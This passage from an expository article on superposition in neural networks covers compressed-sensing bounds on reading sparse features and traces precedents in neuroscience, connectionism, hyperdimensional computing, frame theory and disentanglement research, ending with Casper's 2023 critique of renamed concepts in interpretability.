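| Sparsity | The number of non-zero entries | The probability that each entry is zero |
| Matrix | Must have a suitable structure | Results from training, and may drop features |
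| Goal | Recover the whole vector | Recover important features first |

The limit still holds, since a network can't do better than the best possible algorithm, but the weaker decoder could make it far too generous. Elhage and colleagues asked for tighter bounds in their list of open questions.

### What one linear step can recover

In 2026, several researchers worked out how many dimensions a single linear step needs to work on every sparse input, and how many it needs to work only on typical ones. If n is much larger than m, evenly spread directions have overlaps of about 1/√m. When k features are active, the overlaps in the worst case all have the same sign and add up to a false signal of k/√m. Keeping this below 1 takes about k² dimensions. If the signs are random, most of the overlaps cancel and the false signal is typically about √(k/m), so about k dimensions are enough. Both estimates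 need an additional logarithmic factor, because the false signal must be small on all the inactive features at once.

Garg and colleagues proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n is enough for every input, and that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(n/k). For the lower bound, they showed that with fewer dimensions, some feature's reading vector must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input with those k features active produces a large error. Adding a bias and an activation function to the decoder does not help much.

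*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) showed that on the order of k log n dimensions are enough for typical inputs, where n is the number of features and k is the number active. The result assumes that the directions are random and that the active features are chosen without regard to them. With a million features, ten of them active, and a permitted error of 0.5, Vompa's formula requires about 1,530 dimensions to make the chance of failure 1%. Garg and colleagues' construction, which has to work on every input, requires about 22,000.

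Ivanitskiy and colleagues reached matching conclusions for the ReLU output model itself, with features that are either on or off. When the active features are random and the directions are suitably spread out, the model can identify which features are active as long as their expected number is at most of order m/log n. For the worst inputs, this limit falls to about √m, even with the best-spread directions.

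| Decoder | Inputs | Dimensions needed, without constants | With n = 1,000,000 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | All | k log(n/k) | 115 |
| One linear step | Typical | k log n | 138 |
| One linear step | All | k² log n | 1,382 |

The constants differ between the rows, so the last column shows only how the formulas compare. The limit that Elhage and colleagues borrowed is about right for a typical input, even though their decoder is much weaker than the one the limit was designed for. Typical inputs matter most in training, because training minimises the average loss. But an attacker can choose inputs on which the overlaps add up, and for those the borrowed limit is much too loose. These results are about reading stored features. Adler and Shavit's 2024 bound on computing new features is far stricter, since it grows with roughly the square root of the number of functions.

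Vompa also concluded that a language model might pack features more densely than an ordinary sparse autoencoder can read. The autoencoder's encoder is a single linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity, while a transformer with many layers could in principle refine its estimate several times. To get around this limit, Vompa designed an autoencoder that corrects its estimate repeatedly. The bounds come from random directions, so they don't establish that any language model packs its features this densely.

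### Two kinds of phase change

Compressed sensing also has an abrupt change. Donoho and Jared Tanner showed that recovery by minimising the sum of absolute values depends on two ratios, measurements to entries (m/n) and non-zero entries to measurements (k/m). A curve separates the combinations where recovery almost always succeeds from those where it almost always fails. *Computational Phase Transitions in Binary Compressed Sensing* (2026) notes that the same curve applies to several kinds of random matrix. In a region beyond the curve, the measurements still determine the vector, but this type of method can't find it.

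Elhage and colleagues called the resemblance between the compressed sensing curve and their own phase diagram "suspicious" but could not explain it. The curve describes whether a method recovers a whole vector from its projection through a fixed matrix, whereas the toy model's phase change concerns whether training gives one particular feature a direction.

The best later evidence is the trade-off that Guo and colleagues found between ignoring a feature and representing it. With E features active on average, and strengths between 0 and 2, the two costs per feature are roughly

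ignoring: (4/3) · E/n

representing: (2/3) · E²/(mn) · log(n/E)

The two become comparable when the width m is on the order of E log(n/E), which is the compressed-sensing bound with E in place of k. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this expression equals 265. The changeover also depends on a constant that the formula omits, but in trained networks it moved with E about as predicted.

This confirms a link, but a looser one than a shared phase change. In Guo and colleagues' networks, the fraction of represented features rises smoothly to 1 as the width grows, whereas the best weights in the two-feature model of 2022 change abruptly. The large networks share the location of the boundary with compressed sensing. The estimate for a single linear step suggests that this is because, below roughly that width, the false signals on inactive features are too large for a threshold to separate from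 real ones, so giving every feature a direction is no longer worthwhile. Guo and colleagues also cite work by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that the loss stopped improving below a width that follows the same formula, a first sign that the boundary matters outside toy models.

### Design or interpretation

The contribution notes suggest that compressed sensing mainly influenced how Elhage and colleagues interpreted their experiments. They credit Nicholas Schiefer and Dawn Drain with clarifying the connection, in an entry on theory separate from those on the experiments. The acknowledgements thank Indyk, Alex Dimakis and Dan Yamins for discussing "these results" and advising on how the work might connect to their own fields, so there were already results by then. Indyk was one of the four researchers behind the lower bound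 in the appendix, so the theorem may owe something to that conversation, though the acknowledgements don't include that detail.

Elhage and colleagues justified the model's sparse inputs by the statistics of natural images, citing Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding. The clearest trace of compressed sensing in the design is the transposed matrix, but they had two other reasons for choosing it. When they published, they listed the link between the model's phase changes and those in compressed sensing as an open question.

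Compressed sensing played a larger part in how Elhage and colleagues planned to use their results. If researchers could list all of a network's features and their directions, they would know the matrix that maps feature strengths to activations, and recovering the strengths from an activation vector would be a standard compressed-sensing problem. Elhage and colleagues hoped to use this method to "unfold" a network's activations into those of a larger network without superposition. The hard part is finding the directions, which compressed sensing takes as given.

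## Older ideas credited late or not at all

*Toy Models of Superposition* cited compressed sensing from the start. Several other fields had also worked with overlapping vectors, some decades earlier, but Elhage and colleagues credited them less consistently. A result should be called a rediscovery only if the later paper makes the same claim as the earlier one without citing it, and there is no sign that the idea reached the later authors indirectly.

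| Older work | Preprint of September 2022 | Later web version |
|---|---|---|
| Neural coding | Discussed, citing Thorpe (1989) | Discussed |
| Disentanglement | Discussed, citing Bengio and colleagues (2013) | Discussed at greater length |
| Vector symbolic architectures | Absent | Under "Additional Connections" |
| Frames | Absent | Under "Additional Connections" |
| Van Gelder, Smolensky and Hopfield | Absent | Not discussed |

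The additions came from readers who wrote in after publication. Elhage and colleagues thanked them but said they did not understand this work well enough to review it in detail.

### Sixteen coloured shapes

In neuroscience, a code is a way for a group of neurons to represent things. Elhage and colleagues borrowed an example from Simon Thorpe's 1989 paper on these codes. In the example, four shapes and four colours make 16 possible objects, and each neuron is either on or off.

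| Code | Neurons | Representation of a red square |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron for red squares |
| Compositional | 8 | One neuron for red and one for squares |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as on, off, on, on |

Researchers had used "distributed" for both compositional and dense codes. Elhage and colleagues separated the two meanings. A compositional code represents independent features separately, while a dense code represents more items than there are neurons, which they call superposition.

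Olah (2023) argued in *Distributed Representations* that composition and superposition compete. Four on/off neurons have 16 patterns, so they can represent 16 items if only one occurs at a time. But if two of those items have the patterns 0001 and 0010, showing both at once produces 0011, which already stands for another item. If features can occur in any combination, n features need 2ⁿ patterns, so four neurons can hold only four features. Sparse features fall in between, because combinations that hardly ever occur leave patterns free for other features.

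The codes also differ in what a later neuron can detect with one weighted sum. With the local code, it can respond to black circles and white triangles without responding to black triangles or white circles. It can't do this with the compositional code, because both pairs contain the same colours and shapes, so their total inputs are equal. The compositional code does make a single colour or shape easy to detect, which the dense code generally doesn't.

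Elhage and colleagues thought their focus on how often features occur together distinguished their work from the neuroscience they had encountered. Some visual neurons can't tolerate much superposition because they have to process white noise, which contains every spatial frequency at once. Neurons that direct an arm towards one of several well-separated targets could tolerate a lot, since the arm can reach only one target at a time.

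Psychologists had already tested a closely related idea. *Superposition Catastrophe*, a set of notes on a 2014 study by Bowers and colleagues, describes a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) with a vocabulary of 30 words. Its hidden units learned to respond selectively only when the network had to hold several words at once and could confuse them. The neurons in the 2022 toy models similarly specialise when features often occur together. The preprint doesn't cite the study and nothing suggests that the team knew of it, so this result looks like a rediscovery. The 2014 study has no counterpart to the preprint's phase diagrams or the role of the output ReLU.

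Neuroscience also had a biological version of the privileged basis. Firing uses energy, and if the energy used is proportional to the firing rate, spreading a feature across several neurons takes more energy. A feature of strength 1 uses one unit on a single neuron, but two units if four neurons each fire at 0.5, although both activation vectors have length 1. Elhage and colleagues openly drew on this argument in their preprint, and cited a 2012 review by Ganguli and Sompolinsky for the hypothesis that brain areas compute with sparse codes and compress them to send them along a small number of axons. That resembles the relation between a transformer's MLP layers and its narrower residual stream.

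### What connectionists meant by superposition

The connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, used the word "superposition" long before interpretability researchers did. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that "semantic superposition", in which the same space represents several contents, is what makes a representation distributed. He also defined this mathematically.

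Van Gelder published a definition of superposition in 1991, which the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains. He wanted a stricter criterion for distributed representation than using many units for each item, because a mental image does that too. Under his definition, two contents are superposed if the same units or weights represent both, and this can be a matter of degree. A single set of weights that stores several associations therefore counts. This case is closer to the 2019 work by Cheung and colleagues on storing several models in one network than to the toy models.

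Van Gelder's definition of superposition doesn't require more contents than dimensions. Suppose a two-neuron layer has two orthogonal features at 45 degrees to its axes. They are superposed in his sense, because both neurons help to represent both features, but not in the 2022 sense, because two features fit into two dimensions. The preprint doesn't cite him, but its claim is different and considerably stronger.

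The idea of interference has a closer precedent. Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), represented facts such as "colour = red" by multiplying every entry of a vector for "colour" by every entry of a vector for "red". Several such products can be added together in the same units. To find the colour, one takes the dot product of each column of the resulting table with the "colour" vector. If this vector has length 1 and an overlap of 0.2 with the one for "shape", a red square gives

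red + 0.2 × square

Elhage and colleagues call the unwanted 0.2 interference. Researchers on associative memory had called it crosstalk and studied it as a limit on storage. Hinton (1986) described such memories as attractive because people can recall someone from a partial description, such as an intelligent actor who is also a politician, even if part of the description is wrong.

The standard example is the Hopfield network of 1982, which stores patterns by adding them all into one set of weights. Its capacity is usually given as 0.14 patterns per unit, or about 140 patterns in a network of 1,000 units, though LibreTexts gives about 0.18. Every stored pattern stays in the weights and adds crosstalk whenever the network recalls another, as if every feature in a toy model were always active. In the toy models, only the active features interfere, so rare features can share dimensions with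 much less crosstalk.

The preprint cites neither Smolensky nor Hopfield. Still, interference can hardly be called a rediscovery, because crosstalk in Hopfield networks is textbook material and the team could have learned of it from many places. They used an old idea without tracing its history, and added an account of how the harm from interference depends on sparsity and when training produces interference despite that harm.

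### Computing with sums of random vectors

Smolensky's products grow quickly. If the vectors have 100 entries, one binding takes 10,000 numbers, and binding the result to another vector takes a million. Plate's *Holographic Reduced Representations* avoided this with circular convolution, which combines two vectors into one of the same length. Plate, Pentti Kanerva and others developed methods of this kind, now known as vector symbolic architectures or hyperdimensional computing.

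In a simple version, every concept has a long random vector whose entries are all 1 or −1. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry binds them, and adding vectors stores several things together. A red square becomes

s = colour × red + shape × square

Multiplying s by "colour" cancels the first "colour", because each of its entries squares to 1. The result is the vector for "red" plus what looks like random noise. Comparing the result with all the known vectors identifies "red".

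The noise limits how many vectors such a sum can hold. Suppose we add k vectors of length m, chosen from a vocabulary of n. To check whether a particular vector is in the sum, we take its dot product with the sum and divide by m. The answer is about 1 if the vector is there and about 0 if it isn't, with noise of around √(k/m). If we set the threshold at one half, the noise crosses it with a probability of at most exp(−m/8k). Checking all n vectors without a single mistake, except with probability δ, therefore needs only

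m = 8k ln(n/δ)

dimensions. For ten vectors from a vocabulary of a million and a 1% chance of error, this comes to 1,474. If we also guard against noise that pushes an answer too far in the harmless direction, it comes to about 1,530, the same as Vompa's 2026 result for reading features in superposition. The mathematics of storing random vectors carries over directly.

The designer of a vector symbolic architecture chooses the vectors, usually at random, and decides what to store. Elhage and colleagues added training with their toy models, and asked which directions gradient descent would assign to features and which features it would leave out.

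The older field had a solution to the "binding problem". Suppose a picture contains a red triangle and a blue square. Adding the vectors for "red", "triangle", "blue" and "square" gives the same total as for a picture of a blue triangle and a red square. Binding each colour to its shape before adding gives the two pictures different totals. Elhage and colleagues described this problem in a footnote to the toy models paper and said that their work did not address it.

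That footnote cites an article by Plate called "Distributed representations", so the preprint's reference list includes one of the field's founders even though the preprint doesn't discuss the field. The team could have learned about sums of nearly orthogonal vectors from the article, which makes the case for an independent rediscovery weaker than the missing discussion suggests. Readers kept making the connection. One commenter on Roe and Goldstein's post about alternative toy models pointed out that hyperdimensional computing relies on the same near-orthogonality of random vectors.

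### The Mercedes-Benz triangle

A frame is a generalisation of a basis that allows more vectors than dimensions. The vectors fᵢ form a frame if there are two positive constants A and B for which

A‖x‖² ≤ Σᵢ(fᵢ·x)² ≤ B‖x‖²

holds for every vector x. This guarantees that the frame's vectors together register every direction. If A and B are equal, they register every direction equally strongly, and the frame is tight.

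Three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, form what mathematicians call the Mercedes-Benz frame. It is a tight frame, which means that the squares of a vector's dot products with the arrows add up to the same total for every vector of a given length. If one arrow points straight up, the dot products for x = (0, 1) are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and their squares add up to 1.5. For x = (1, 0), the dot products are 0, 0.87 and −0.87, and their squares again add up to 1.5. Elhage and colleagues note in the web version of their paper that this frame is equivalent to the triangles in their toy models.

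The link goes further than one shape. The dimensionality D of a feature has the same sum in its denominator, with x pointing along the feature's own direction. In a tight frame of n unit vectors in m dimensions the sum is n/m, so every feature has

D = m/n

This formula gives all five fractions that the 2022 experiments found, from 3/4 for the tetrahedron to 3/8 for the square antiprism.

Tight frames also have the least interference by the linear model's measure. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n at least m, the squared overlaps between different vectors add up to at least n²/m − n, and only tight frames reach this minimum. For six vectors in three dimensions, the minimum is 6. Three antipodal pairs and the six lines through an icosahedron's corners both reach it, so they tied on that measure even though their largest overlaps differ greatly.

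The sum ignores the sign of an overlap, so it can't explain why a network with an output ReLU tends toward negative overlaps. It also can't explain how many features a network keeps. But the triangle seems to be a rediscovery, because mathematicians had already described the arrangement, the preprint didn't cite them, and there is no sign of their influence. The new finding was that networks settle into such arrangements by themselves when features are sparse.

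### Disentanglement and the missing axes

Disentanglement researchers try to separate the factors behind data, a goal that Elhage and colleagues traced to a 2013 review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Much of this work involves training generative models, which produce images from a short list of numbers called a latent vector. Ideally, one number would control rotation and another lighting. Early methods often required the factors to be known in advance, and methods for finding them without labels began to appear around 2016.

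The latent space of such a model usually has no privileged basis, so the factors can lie along any directions. Elhage and colleagues described disentanglement as an attempt to impose a basis. In the web version, they added that neurons already have one, so a neuron that mixes several features needs explaining, and superposition is a possible explanation.

Elhage and colleagues also suggested that superposition might be one reason disentanglement is difficult. Disentanglement research often assumes a few important factors, but a model may instead depend on many rare ones that matter only collectively. Some generative models make this worse by requiring the latent variables to follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is zero 90% of the time, and otherwise evenly spread between −1 and 1, has a kurtosis of 18, but the sum of 50 independent features of this kind has a kurtosis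 of 3.3. A model could therefore satisfy the requirement by mixing many sparse features in every latent variable. This is a good hypothesis, but they had not studied generative models and didn't test it.

### Are neurons better than random directions?

Earlier experiments had also examined whether networks have a privileged basis. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single units of a classifier, and those that scored highest along random directions. They found that both groups seemed to have recognisable themes, and so doubted that single units were special.

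In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues (2017) replaced this visual impression with a count of the distinct concepts that had a matching unit. They found matches by comparing the regions where each unit fired with regions that people had labelled. Randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, kept all the information in the layer but reduced the number of concepts by about 80%. This drop is much stronger evidence than a few coherent sets of images, which a random direction can also produce.

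Olah knew of these results, because *Feature Visualization*, which he co-wrote in 2017, discussed both before reporting that random directions look interpretable less often than neurons. The 2022 preprint cites Bau and colleagues' work only as an example of interpretable neurons and doesn't cite Szegedy and colleagues. The missing credit is a flaw, but the team didn't rediscover the idea, since it already knew of the earlier work and made a different claim. The earlier tests showed that axes matter in some layers. Under the 2021 definition, they matter because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate, which implies that rotating the axes should matter much less in a residual stream.

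### The charge of renaming

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that people working on interpretability for AI safety had become insular and were reinventing or renaming existing work. He had heard them advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature. In a survey of interpretability he had co-written, only one of 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew significantly on work from the safety community.

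Casper's main example was superposition. He thought "polysemanticity" and "superposition" were new names for what others called entanglement, and that two groups were working on the same problem without learning from each other. He pointed out that *Zoom In* had mentioned the older field without citing a paper, and that Arora and colleagues had written about polysemous words and superposition in 2016. He acknowledged that the related-work section of "Toy Models" was much more thorough.

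The complaint about citations is fair, but entanglement and superposition are different. A representation can be entangled just because its axes do not line up with its features, and methods that look for better axes cannot give every feature its own axis when there are more features than dimensions. Casper's own list of precedents mixes the two ideas, grouping Thorpe's codes, entangled representations and Arora's word senses, although only some of them involve more items than dimensions.

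Casper had a stronger case when he complained that *Softmax Linear Units* barely engaged with earlier work on competition between neurons and so made its method seem newer than it was. AlexNet, from 2012, includes a similar step, which divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels. AlexNet's designers wanted better accuracy rather than readable neurons, but the mechanism was similar enough to deserve a mention.

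Casper also compared explaining a network's mechanisms to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification. One reader replied that this was an interesting parallel but not really a case of reinvention, and that toy problems had often led to theories that worked on real ones. Another thought that reframing old ideas could be valuable in itself. Casper answered that the different vocabularies had confused and limited him, and that disentanglement research had produced more useful methods.

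Olah's note on composition and superposition, published that May, bears on Casper's charge, though it doesn't mention him. Olah didn't claim that his distinction between the two was new. He thought other researchers had quite possibly drawn it before, and he asked readers for references. He also explained why a shared label can mislead, since people had used "distributed" for two strategies with nearly opposite strengths. Composition lets a network generalise to new combinations, whereas superposition lets it represent more things than it has neurons, and people had often credited distributed representations with both strengths at once.

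The dispute did not permanently divide the field. Casper and three Anthropic researchers were among the many co-authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Six months earlier, *Relational Composition* (2024) had urged interpretability researchers to make more use of existing ideas about how vectors combine. Its argument suggests that the binding problem has some practical importance, because a language model may keep track of which attribute belongs to which object by using "ID" vectors, which point to an item without describing it. These vectors have no meaning in terms of the input, so researchers who look only for directions with recognisable meanings could miss them.
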